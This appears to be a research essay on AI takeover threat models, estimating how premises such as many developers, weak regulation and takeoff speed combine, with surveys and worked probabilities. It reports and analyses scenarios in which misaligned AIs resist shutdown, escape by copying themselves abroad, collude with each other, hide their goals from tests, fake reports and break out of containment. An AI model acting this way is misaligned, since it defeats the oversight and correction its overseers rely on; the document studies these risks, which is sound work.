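People often associate a slow takeoff with many powerful AI systems and a fast one with a single system. Kokotajlo's story and the flash economy are exceptions.

In a comment on the comparison, Martin described two extremes for the value of a one-year lead, supposing that a year of AI progress is worth a century at today's pace. If the rest of the world doesn't speed up, a company one year ahead has a century's advantage. If everything speeds up equally, including rivals' ability to catch up, a one-year lead is as hard to get as a hundred-year lead would be now. Martin expected something in between, because new ideas spread partly through human institutions, which AI would speed up less than it speeds up research.

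In the flash economy, several systems hold power because the breakthrough leaks or its developers share it, even though the scenario unfolds within months. So the number of winners depends on how quickly a lead grows compared with how quickly others can copy the breakthrough, not just on takeoff speed.

All four premises can therefore be true when AI first matches human experts, and one system can still win later. Suppose the premises hold with probability 0.2 and failure follows half the time, so the probability that both happen is 0.10. If a third of those failures end with a single winner, the probability of multipolar failure is about 0.067. The remaining 0.033 still counts toward the total probability of catastrophe.

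### Rival AI systems in a fast takeoff

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes several rival AI systems in a takeoff that lasts months. It differs from *AI 2027* mainly in that two American companies are only a month behind the leader, and the leader's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists a shutdown.

Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then forms an alliance with China's best AI, which is also misaligned. The American president orders Agent-4 to be shut down, but it has already escaped. It leaks copies of itself across the internet, and more than a dozen governments start using it. After a drone attack on a data centre and threats of nuclear war, the two misaligned systems make a deal with Elara-3, a mostly aligned American AI. Humans survive, but the misaligned systems get three quarters of space.

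So rival AI systems don't require a slow takeoff. The story begins with only four leading developers, so it might not count as having many owners if the threshold is five. The American government controls more computing power for training AI than the rest of the world combined, and it orders the dangerous system out of use within weeks of the first strong evidence against it. The order fails because copies exist abroad, so authority over most of the world's computing power may not be enough to stop such a system.

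The scenario still needs independent goals, because without them Agent-4 has no reason to escape. But humans keep a quarter of space only because the AI systems also have different goals from each other. The scenario's lead author thinks that having more leading companies makes both aligned and misaligned AI more likely. If each company independently has a 0.3 chance of building an aligned system, three companies have a 0.66 chance of producing at least one aligned system and a 0.97 chance of producing at least one misaligned system, compared with 0.3 and 0.7 for a single company. Whether having more companies is safer depends on which systems would win a conflict.

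The scenario is good evidence that these premises can fit together, but not that they are likely to. The lead author thinks the deal between the AI systems could also have collapsed into a world war, and chose to have it hold largely because that outcome was easier to think through. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises.

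### Takeover by moderately capable AI

In most takeover stories, humanity defends itself fairly competently, so the AI has to be brilliant to win. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 post by Ihor Kendiukhov on artificial superintelligence (ASI), considers scenarios where the defence is terrible and AI only slightly better than humans might win. For example, a minister might order a company to turn off its safety filters because they hurt competitiveness, or companies might reject an alignment technique because it adds 2% to costs. People might openly help a misaligned AI develop a virus.

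Kendiukhov gives examples of past carelessness. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the reward signal in a training run, so the model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment had to run to a computer to stop an AI agent from deleting emails. These cases show that experts make basic mistakes with AI. But the mistakes did little harm, so they are weak evidence about how people would respond to a disaster that killed thousands.

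In this kind of story, AI doesn't have to get far beyond human level, so the catastrophe could happen before much of a takeoff, fast or slow. The story doesn't need AI to have many owners either, although one of Kendiukhov's examples is technical secrets leaking to groups with no safety culture. It depends mostly on weak regulation, in the broad sense that the people with the power to respond ignore the danger or make it worse. Most versions also need misaligned AI, but a version in which someone uses an obedient system to make a virus doesn't.

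Kendiukhov says the probability of such failures isn't negligible but gives no number. A story with so many mistakes looks unlikely by the follow-up's test of crucial decisions, unless the same incompetence causes most of them. A commenter's better objection is that AI without superintelligence is much less likely to kill everyone. A smaller disaster could wreck the chip factories and laboratories that AI progress depends on, leaving survivors and no stronger AI. Another commenter hoped for a near-miss that would make organisations more careful, and Kendiukhov agreed that most futures in which humanity survives probably include one.

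### What researchers thought in 2020

The most direct evidence about how likely experts considered these stories is several years old. Clarke also worked on a survey that Clarke, apc and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to give the probability that each of these scenarios was responsible:

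| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Influence-seeking systems fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence. |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some influence. |
| War | AI makes a war between humans catastrophic. |
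| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe. |
| Other | Anything else. |

The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other", while the averages were 15% to 18% and 25%. Superintelligence averaged 16%, Part II 16% and Part I 18%, so Christiano's two scenarios together got about twice as much probability as the single superintelligence. But either of his scenarios could happen with only a few owners, so the survey doesn't show how likely the researchers thought it was that there would be many owners.

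The averages are similar, but people disagreed a lot. Few divided 100% evenly among the six options, which would have given each about 17%. Almost two thirds gave at least three scenarios 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one person. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

These shares apply only if a catastrophe happens. Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full results, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that the researchers' median estimate for an AI catastrophe was about 10%. Christiano's two scenarios would then have a combined probability of about 0.10 × 0.34, or 3.4%, though this mixes a median with averages. Alexander adds that people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about AI pursuing the wrong goals.

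The survey took place before Critch published the Production Web and more than four years before *Gradual Disempowerment*. Researchers who worried about competitive erosion had to put it under Part I or "other". The results show what one community thought in 2020, and its members might divide the probability quite differently now.

Newer surveys have used different questions. Severin Field noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field's survey of 111 AI experts is more useful for judging the premise that AI would have goals of its own. About half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 37% agreed that future AI would be a tool without its own goals. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

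*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. If governments and companies did nothing new, the experts gave competition between AI developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to 7%, and their estimate for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%. This supports treating weak regulation as an important premise, especially in stories about competition. However, $100 billion of damage counted as a catastrophe, and the 24 risks overlap, so these percentages aren't shares of existential risk.

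In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030. The estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly. Faster progress might therefore make catastrophe more likely overall, even if it rules out some of the slow stories. But slow progress in this forecast means that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, which is different from a slow takeoff after AI reaches human level.

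Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the most likely main cause of an existential catastrophe. This is the closest recent equivalent to the 2020 question, which was put to experts. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers and competitive pressure 10%. Kauk thinks the answers largely repeat what people have written. Allowing only one cause per answer also exaggerates the leading cause. If every model rated loss of control just slightly more likely than competition, all the answers would be loss of control. That category includes takeovers by one system or by many, so the 88% can't be divided between unipolar and multipolar stories.

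## How the four premises affect one another

Six of the seven stories require two or three of the four premises, so anyone estimating the stories' probabilities needs to know whether one premise makes another more likely. The four premises form six pairs, and the arithmetic is the same whichever premise in a pair causes the other. For example, if a slow takeoff makes many owners more likely, learning that there are many owners is also evidence for a slow takeoff.

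The premises describe the world from the time AI first matches human experts onward. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 predates that point, so it is better evidence that a mechanism exists than of how strong it will be.

### Slow takeoff and many owners

A slow takeoff makes many owners more likely. Suppose the leading developer takes three years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. By then, a rival four months behind will have had human-level AI for 32 months and will be close to superintelligence too. If the takeoff lasts only three months, the same rival won't have reached human level when the leader finishes.

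The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now roughly four months behind the best proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

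These figures may make the followers look closer than they are. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the longer lag is probably more accurate.

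A lead of four months can also become more valuable without getting any longer. If AI capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, a four-month lead makes the leader 1.26 times as capable as its rival. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every two months, the same lead makes it four times as capable.

A slow takeoff doesn't fully protect rivals from this, because it also gives a small advantage more time to compound. Suppose two developers start out equally capable, but one improves by 10% a month and the other by 8%. The faster one is 1.25 times as capable as the other after a year, and 1.94 times as capable after three years.

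More computing power could produce that sort of advantage. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (roughly 3% to 12%). They expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028. This comparison covers only one site in each country, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, also find that Huawei is set to produce chips with about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia's.

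Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier anyway. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's model a score of 55 when it launched in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53. So far, followers have copied or rediscovered ideas fast enough to make up for much of their shortage of chips. This supports the view that more time helps rivals, as long as they can keep copying during the takeoff.

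### Many owners and weak regulation

With many owners, anyone who slows down alone loses ground to the rest. OpenAI made this argument in November 2026, after pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it called a competitive cost. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's proposal that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. OpenAI didn't specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

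A company has an interest in rules that also slow its competitors, so the proposal alone would be weak evidence. The pause is better evidence because it shows that a developer can hold back without a rule, but also that holding back gives it a reason to want one.

Regulation in turn affects the number of owners. Expensive licensing or security requirements can drive out small developers, and export controls can deprive whole countries of chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for exports of advanced American AI chips involving data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The rule was meant to keep China from using American chips abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million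 of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Such sales would help Chinese developers catch up, so the number of serious competitors depends partly on US export policy.

The AI Futures Project's scenario about rival AI systems has a more drastic example. An AI removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. Congress then orders developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing. Months later, the president uses emergency powers to transfer most of the leading company's computing power to a competitor that has just absorbed another rival. The government thus goes from inspecting three strong companies to concentrating power in one. The scenario is fictional, but its steps are plausible.

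Both effects make many owners and weak regulation more likely to occur together. The correlation is far from perfect, because export controls can reduce the number of owners without restraining the ones that remain. For example, there could be three American companies with plenty of chips and hardly any safety rules.

The number of governments may also matter more than the number of companies. A thousand companies in two countries need rules from only two governments, while ten companies in ten countries may need rules from ten. If every government must agree and each does so independently with probability 0.9, the chance of agreement is 81% with two governments and 35% with ten. The regulatory competition in Critch's Production Web also depends on having many jurisdictions. Having many companies could even help regulators, because no single company would be powerful enough to dictate terms.

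### Slow takeoff and weak regulation

A slow takeoff gives governments more time and probably more warnings, so it makes weak regulation less likely. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how much time people need. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test of their hacking ability and compromised the systems of Hugging Face. The response came in stages:

- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security. It cited the incident, along with early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.
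- On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.
- On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models now train without internet access, and the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

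A single company with full control over its own models and a strong reason to act took three months to get from the first announcement to the full set of safeguards. That is a twelfth of a three-year takeoff, but a very fast takeoff could be over in that time. Governments usually need longer because they have to negotiate, pass laws and hire people who can enforce them.

More time doesn't guarantee more warnings. If one AI runs a factory and another audits it, two short-sighted AIs might fake a quarterly report together, get caught and alarm everybody. AIs that plan far ahead might foresee this and behave perfectly until people can no longer stop them. Early accidents can also weaken the institutions that ought to respond, for example if an AI adviser misleads a government into disastrous policies and the public stops trusting the government. Companies can also use the extra years to lobby.

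The warnings of 2026 haven't produced a clear change in American policy. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Donald Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" to manage carefully, but rejected regulation that would stifle it. It isn't clear how much regulation he was rejecting, because two reports quote him differently. The Bloomberg article in Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

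The difference between opposing "globalist" rules and opposing "robust" ones matters for this premise, because only the first leaves open the possibility that the United States could shut down dangerous systems itself. If the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, that ability could be enough to make the premise false without any international agreement.

Despite these doubts, the direction of influence is easiest to defend for slow takeoff and weak regulation. A slow takeoff gives regulators more time to act. Hidden problems or lobbying could cancel that benefit, but it is hard to see why regulators would usually do better with less time.

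### Many owners and independent goals

A thousand owners may not have AI systems with a thousand different goals, because most of them may use the same few models. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, counts only four substantive providers of closed models and describes the use of open ones as "brutally concentrated". Suppose four models have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market. A standard measure of diversity, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives an effective number of 3.3 models, however many customers they have.

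Models from different companies also resemble one another. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of over 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random mistakes would match only a third of the time. The largest and most accurate models made the most similar errors, and errors were still similar between models with different providers or designs.

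Similar training data probably explains some of this, and developers also train models on one another's output. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three American resources that Chinese developers have relied on: the output of American models, smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad. The US government and American AI companies acted against all three in November 2026. If they succeed, there may be fewer strong competitors, but the remaining models may have less in common.

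Models can make the same mistakes without having the same goals, just as two students can learn the same errors from a bad textbook but want different careers. The study is therefore good evidence that many systems could fail together, but weaker evidence that they would have the same goals.

Correlated failure alone matters for Christiano's influence-seeking story, in which many systems break down at once. Suppose a crisis gives each of ten models a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that at least six fail is about 0.015%. If they all share one flaw and so fail together, the chance is 10%. But people who find the shared flaw may be able to fix every model in the same way.

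Having many owners therefore makes AI systems' goals more independent of *one another*, but less than the number of owners suggests. Owners who retrain an open-weight model can make its goals more distinctive, deliberately or by accident. It is less certain how having many owners affects whether systems share their *owners'* goals. More owners means more chances for a careless one to deploy a badly trained system, but customers with a wide choice can also reject systems that don't follow instructions.

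### Weak regulation and independent goals

Weak regulation makes it more likely that deployed systems have goals of their own. Regulators can require tests that keep some misaligned systems out of use, though they can't make training produce the right goals. Suppose 30% of the systems that developers want to deploy have goals their owners wouldn't approve of. If strict tests catch 80% of these and reject no good systems, about 8% of the deployed systems are misaligned. If lax tests catch only 20%, the figure is about 26%.

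The Hugging Face incident shows that such tests have to start early, because the models involved were still in internal testing. A law that applied only to products on sale would have missed it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Since they were taking part in a hacking test, the incident is better evidence that containment was weak than that the models had lasting goals of their own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* concludes that the whole industry needs stronger safety and security standards.

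Companies have their own reasons to look for misaligned systems, which weakens the link with regulation. OpenAI tightened its monitoring without waiting for a law, even though this adds about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power for research. Companies are therefore likely to do some testing voluntarily, but less than if every company had to.

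A more serious problem is that strict tests may not work. If misaligned systems learn to hide their goals, so that the strict tests also catch only 20%, then about 26% of deployed systems are misaligned under either regime. Using AI to check AI may not help much. Gradient Institute warns that similar models may all approve something because they share a blind spot. It recommends adding human review, rule-based checks and AI judges with different training.

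Misaligned goals also tend to lead to stronger regulation if people notice them. The incident prompted OpenAI to ask for industry-wide rules, and a worse one might persuade governments to impose them. Hidden misalignment, however, can persist under weak regulation for years. Weak regulation and independent goals are probably still correlated, but only to the extent that tests can find misalignment that people would otherwise miss.

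### Slow takeoff and independent goals

A slow takeoff gives people more time to find and correct bad goals, but it also gives influence-seeking systems more time to gain responsibility by performing well. Which effect is larger depends on how well the corrections work.

Suppose 10% of deployed systems seek influence. Each year, corrections reduce the odds that a given system seeks influence by 40%, while replacing systems with better performers multiplies those odds by 1.5. The combined effect is to multiply the odds by 0.9 a year, so the share falls to about 9% after one year and 6% after five. If replacement doubles the odds instead, they grow by a factor of 1.2 a year, and the share rises to about 12% after one year and 22% after five. A slow takeoff therefore gives the stronger effect more time to compound, but nobody has good measurements of either effect.

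AI Futures Project's scenario includes both. Researchers at one company realise that their AI seems to cheat less mainly because its cheating has become harder to catch. The company raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9% and retrains the model, but still can't rule out that the model is just cheating more subtly. A competitor then uses the company's research on inspecting models to train a mostly aligned model. AI does much of the work, and all this takes a few months.

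That speed suggests another reason for doubt. The important quantity may be the amount of safety research that people and AI do before superintelligence, rather than the number of years before it arrives. If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, a fast takeoff might allow nearly as much of it. However, some of that research needs calendar time, such as seeing how systems behave over years of use.

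A long takeoff could also make systems' goals either more or less similar. Owners would have time to develop specialised models, but a few models would also have time to dominate the market. With so many opposing effects, a forecaster has little reason to assume a correlation in either direction.

### Rivalry, competence and cheap AI

A common cause can also make two premises correlated. Suppose that it is present with probability q and that its presence changes the premises' probabilities by a and b. If the premises are otherwise independent, the chance that both are true differs from the simple product by

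q × (1 − q) × a × b

For example, suppose there is an even chance of intense rivalry between states, which would raise the probability of weak regulation by 0.3 and lower that of slow takeoff by 0.2. The probability of both weak regulation and slow takeoff is then lower than the product of their separate probabilities by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.5 percentage points. A moderate common cause has only a small effect on one pair of premises, but it can affect several pairs at once.

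Three common causes seem especially important. The table gives the most likely effect of each on the four premises:

| Common cause | Many owners | Independent goals | Weak regulation | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Mixed | More likely | More likely | Less likely |
| Competent institutions | Mixed | Less likely | Less likely | More likely |
| Cheap diffusion of AI | More likely | Mixed | More likely | Mixed |

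Trump has repeatedly rejected broad international governance of AI, arguing that it could hold the United States back against China, Hürriyet Daily News reports. At the Shenzhen talks, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Both countries could share that goal, but it isn't an enforceable rule. While they race each other, both have reasons to develop AI quickly and spend less time testing it.

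Rivalry between countries has a mixed effect on the number of owners. Each country wants at least one strong developer of its own, which makes a worldwide monopoly less likely. But each may also merge its companies to move faster, and try to cut off the other's chip supply. Chip controls can slow development in one country while the race speeds it up in the other, so the effect of rivalry on takeoff is less certain than its effect on regulation.

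Governments and companies that handle technology well would write better rules and test their systems more carefully. They might also slow the takeoff on purpose. OpenAI has called for "pacing the frontier", with joint action by developers and government measures to monitor them and change their incentives. If that happened, strong regulation would cause the slow takeoff, so slow takeoff and weak regulation would be even less likely to occur together.

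But a government may be able to regulate AI and not want to. The US government wrote a rule about chips in five foreign countries only days before its president spoke against regulating AI. A government that can trace chips abroad could probably learn to supervise large training runs at home, so American safety rules seem to be weak more by choice than from inability. A government can change its mind quickly after an accident, but if it has no experts or inspectors, it needs time to hire them. A forecaster should therefore estimate ability and willingness separately.

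Competence is a real-world cause of correlation between the premises, whereas Carlsmith traced the correlations he discussed to one forecaster's outlook. Competence could raise or lower the number of owners, since a competent government might break up monopolies or might license only a few developers.

**Cheap diffusion of AI.** Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 at launch, and Moonshot released its weights twelve days later. Low prices alone let more people use a model without giving them control over it. But a company that downloads the weights can keep running and modifying the model whatever Moonshot decides, as long as it has enough chips.

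Once a model's weights are public, governments cannot recall every copy, but they could still order large data centres to stop running the model. Public weights therefore make weak regulation more likely but not inevitable. Their effect on the systems' goals is harder to predict. If everybody uses the same downloaded model, the goals will probably be similar. Widespread retraining would make them more varied and might produce more systems that disobey their owners.

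Diffusion could speed up the takeoff by giving more researchers good tools, or slow it down because cheap copies reduce the profits that pay for the next frontier model. The slowing effect seems limited so far. Interconnects AI observes that many people still pay for the best closed models, which keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks.

The final table combines the direct effects with these common causes. "Together" means that each premise makes the other more likely, and "apart" means less likely. The last column rates confidence in the direction of the effect, not its size.

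| Pair | Direction | Main reason for doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff and many owners | Together | A small lead may compound over a long takeoff. | Moderate |
| Many owners and weak regulation | Together | Export controls can reduce the number of owners without making the rest safer. | Moderate |
| Slow takeoff and weak regulation | Apart | Systems that hide their goals may give no warning. | Fairly high |
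| Many owners and independent goals | Weakly together | Many owners may use the same few models, and customers may reject disobedient ones. | Low for goals that differ from owners' goals, moderate for goals that differ from one another |
| Weak regulation and independent goals | Together | Strict tests may miss hidden goals, and visible ones may lead to stricter rules. | Moderate |
| Slow takeoff and independent goals | Unclear | Extra time helps both repair and selection for influence. | Low |

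## The four premises worked through with numbers

This example assigns a probability to each of the four premises, then corrects their simple product step by step. All the inputs are illustrative, so the results show how the calculation behaves but are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

Take a probability of 0.7 for many owners, 0.5 for independent goals, 0.6 for weak regulation and 0.6 for slow takeoff. If the premises are independent, the probability that all four hold is

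0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.126

Without the assumption of independence, these four figures only place the answer somewhere between 0 and 0.5.

### Adding rivalry between states

Now suppose there is an even chance of intense rivalry between states, which changes the premises like this:

| Premise | With rivalry | Without rivalry | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many owners | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Independent goals | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
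| Weak regulation | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The overall figures are the same as before. The example assumes that rivalry increases the number of developers, although it could also lead countries to merge their developers. For simplicity, it also assumes that rivalry has no effect on takeoff speed.

If the premises are otherwise independent, the calculation is:

- With rivalry: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.2916
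- Without rivalry: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036
- Overall: 0.5 × 0.2916 + 0.5 × 0.036 = 0.164

Rivalry raises the joint probability by 30%, because futures with many owners also tend to have weak regulation and independent goals.

### Giving regulators more time

A slow takeoff should make weak regulation less likely. Suppose it lowers the probability of weak regulation from 0.9 to 0.85 with rivalry, and from 0.3 to 0.15 without it. To keep the overall figures fixed, a fast takeoff has to raise the probability to 0.975 with rivalry and 0.525 without it. For example, 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.975 is still 0.9.

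Only the futures with a slow takeoff count towards the joint probability, so the calculation becomes:

- With rivalry: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.2754
- Without rivalry: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.018
- Overall: 0.5 × 0.2754 + 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.147

The second correction cancels almost half of the first, and the result is about 16% above the simple product. Increasing the probability of independent goals from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the simple product by 20%. With correlations of this size, a small mistake in one input matters as much as ignoring the correlations.

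Correcting for only one of the two dependences can be worse than correcting for neither. In this example, weak regulation has a probability of 0.5 if all we know is that takeoff is slow. Using that figure and leaving the others unchanged gives 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.105, which is further from 0.147 than the original 0.126. If we also know that there are many owners and independent goals, the probability of rivalry rises from 0.5 to 0.73, which raises the probability of weak regulation to 0.66 even with a slow takeoff.

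The size of the error also depends on which premises a story requires. None of the seven takeover stories compared earlier requires all four, but two of them require different sets of three:

| Premises required | Simple product | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent goals, weak regulation and slow takeoff (Christiano's influence-seeking story) | 0.180 | 0.171 |
| Many owners, independent goals and weak regulation (Critch's Production Web) | 0.210 | 0.273 |
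| All four | 0.126 | 0.147 |

With the same inputs, the simple product is slightly too high for Christiano's story and almost a quarter too low for Critch's Production Web. The Production Web doesn't need a slow takeoff, so the extra time for regulators doesn't reduce its probability.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a similar correction to a published model with four layers of protection. In that model, catastrophe requires that AI progress doesn't stall, that people don't ban the research, that alignment fails, and that people can't detect and disable dangerous systems. A forecaster with no idea about any of these might give each a 50% chance, which makes catastrophe 6.25% likely. But some ways of overseeing AI rely on aligned AI, so they can't work if alignment fails. If half of the methods are like this, the chance that oversight fails rises to 75% and the chance of catastrophe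 to 9.4%. Grossi then adds a third kind of method, which relies on a ban, and gets 10.4%.

This is a good reason to ask what one layer's failure rules out in the next. The exact figures are less convincing because they depend on how many kinds of oversight the forecaster lists and on weighting each kind equally. A forecaster who split the methods that don't rely on AI into several kinds would get a lower number without learning anything new.

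### From the premises to a catastrophe

Suppose failure has a probability of 0.3 when all four premises hold and 0.1 when at least one doesn't. The total is then:

- All four premises hold: 0.147 × 0.3 = 0.044
- At least one doesn't: 0.853 × 0.1 = 0.085
- Total: 0.129

A forecaster who stopped at 0.044 would miss two thirds of the risk. The next table varies the failure rate in the other futures and leaves everything else alone:

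| Failure rate when a premise is false | Risk from those futures | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.129 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.215 |

Ignoring the correlations would have put the story's contribution at 0.038 instead of 0.044, an error of about 0.006. Leaving out the other futures causes a larger error if their failure rate is above about 0.7%. Above about 5%, they contribute more than the story does.

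Correlation matters more if it is much stronger than in this example. If the joint probability were at its upper limit of 0.5, the story would contribute 0.15, which is 0.112 more than the simple product gives. Leaving out the other futures would then be the bigger mistake only if their failure rate were above about 22%.

The two failure rates are hard to estimate, for different reasons. The 0.3 has to describe a world with intense rivalry, because 94% of the futures in which all four premises hold are like that. Someone who pictures a world with an average level of cooperation when choosing this figure will probably set it too low.

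The 0.1 has to cover everything else, including a sudden takeover by one system, deliberate misuse and routes nobody has thought of. Grossi describes the same difficulty with a catch-all for unknown ways to *survive*. Adding a fifth layer of protection called "other", with a 50% chance of failing, halves the 6.25% to about 3.1%. But if "other" contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the 6.25% falls to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many unknown ways there are, so Grossi doubts that any particular number or range for the catch-all is justified.

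A catch-all category for catastrophe has this problem too, and in the example that category accounts for most of the risk. Forecasters can reduce the problem by removing known routes from the catch-all and estimating them separately, but some of the catch-all will always remain.

### Adding routes that overlap

A forecaster who estimates routes to catastrophe separately can make the opposite mistake to the multiple-stage fallacy, listing many routes and adding their probabilities instead of multiplying too many stages. The sum is correct only if no two routes can happen together. In general, the probability that at least one happens is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum.

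In the table of stories, the premises of Christiano's story hold with probability 0.171 and those of Critch's with probability 0.273. Adding these gives 0.444, but this counts twice the futures in which all four premises hold, which have probability 0.147. Subtracting 0.147 once gives a probability of 0.297 that at least one story's premises hold, so the sum is about 50% too high.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone into five pathways. In four of them, a state, another institution, an individual or an AI intends the killing, and in the fifth nobody does. They point out that human survival requires preventing all five.

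Suppose each of the five pathways has a probability of 0.2. Adding them gives 1, which would mean humanity is certain to die. If the pathways are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. If all five depend on the same failure of government and happen only together, that chance is 0.2.

Adding can still be right if each figure is the probability that humanity actually dies by that pathway and each catastrophe is assigned to only one pathway, since humanity can die only once. It is wrong if each figure is the probability that a pathway would kill everyone if nothing else had done so first. People often estimate this second kind of figure because it is natural to think about one danger at a time.

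Few people write such a sum down. People more often say that the case for AI risk is disjunctive, and leave the reader with the impression that the total must be high. That is harder to check than an explicit sum because it comes without figures or any statement of how much the routes overlap.

### Why the product of uncertain numbers is skewed

Nobody knows the inputs exactly. Suppose each of the original four probabilities is independently either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal chance. The sixteen possible combinations are then equally likely, and their products range from 0.024 to 0.403. The average product is still 0.126, but eleven of the sixteen are below that average, and the median is 0.098.

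The products are skewed because equal percentage errors in opposite directions don't cancel when we multiply. If one input is 40% too low and another is 40% too high, the product is 0.6 × 1.4, or 84% of what it should be. A few combinations with several high inputs give much larger products, and these raise the average.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates built an estimate of AI risk around this effect. Bates surveyed 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic, using six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asked about a catastrophe in which it escapes human control. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%:

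| Step, given the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI. | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage. | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone. | 57.0% |
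| This is an existential catastrophe. | 87.2% |

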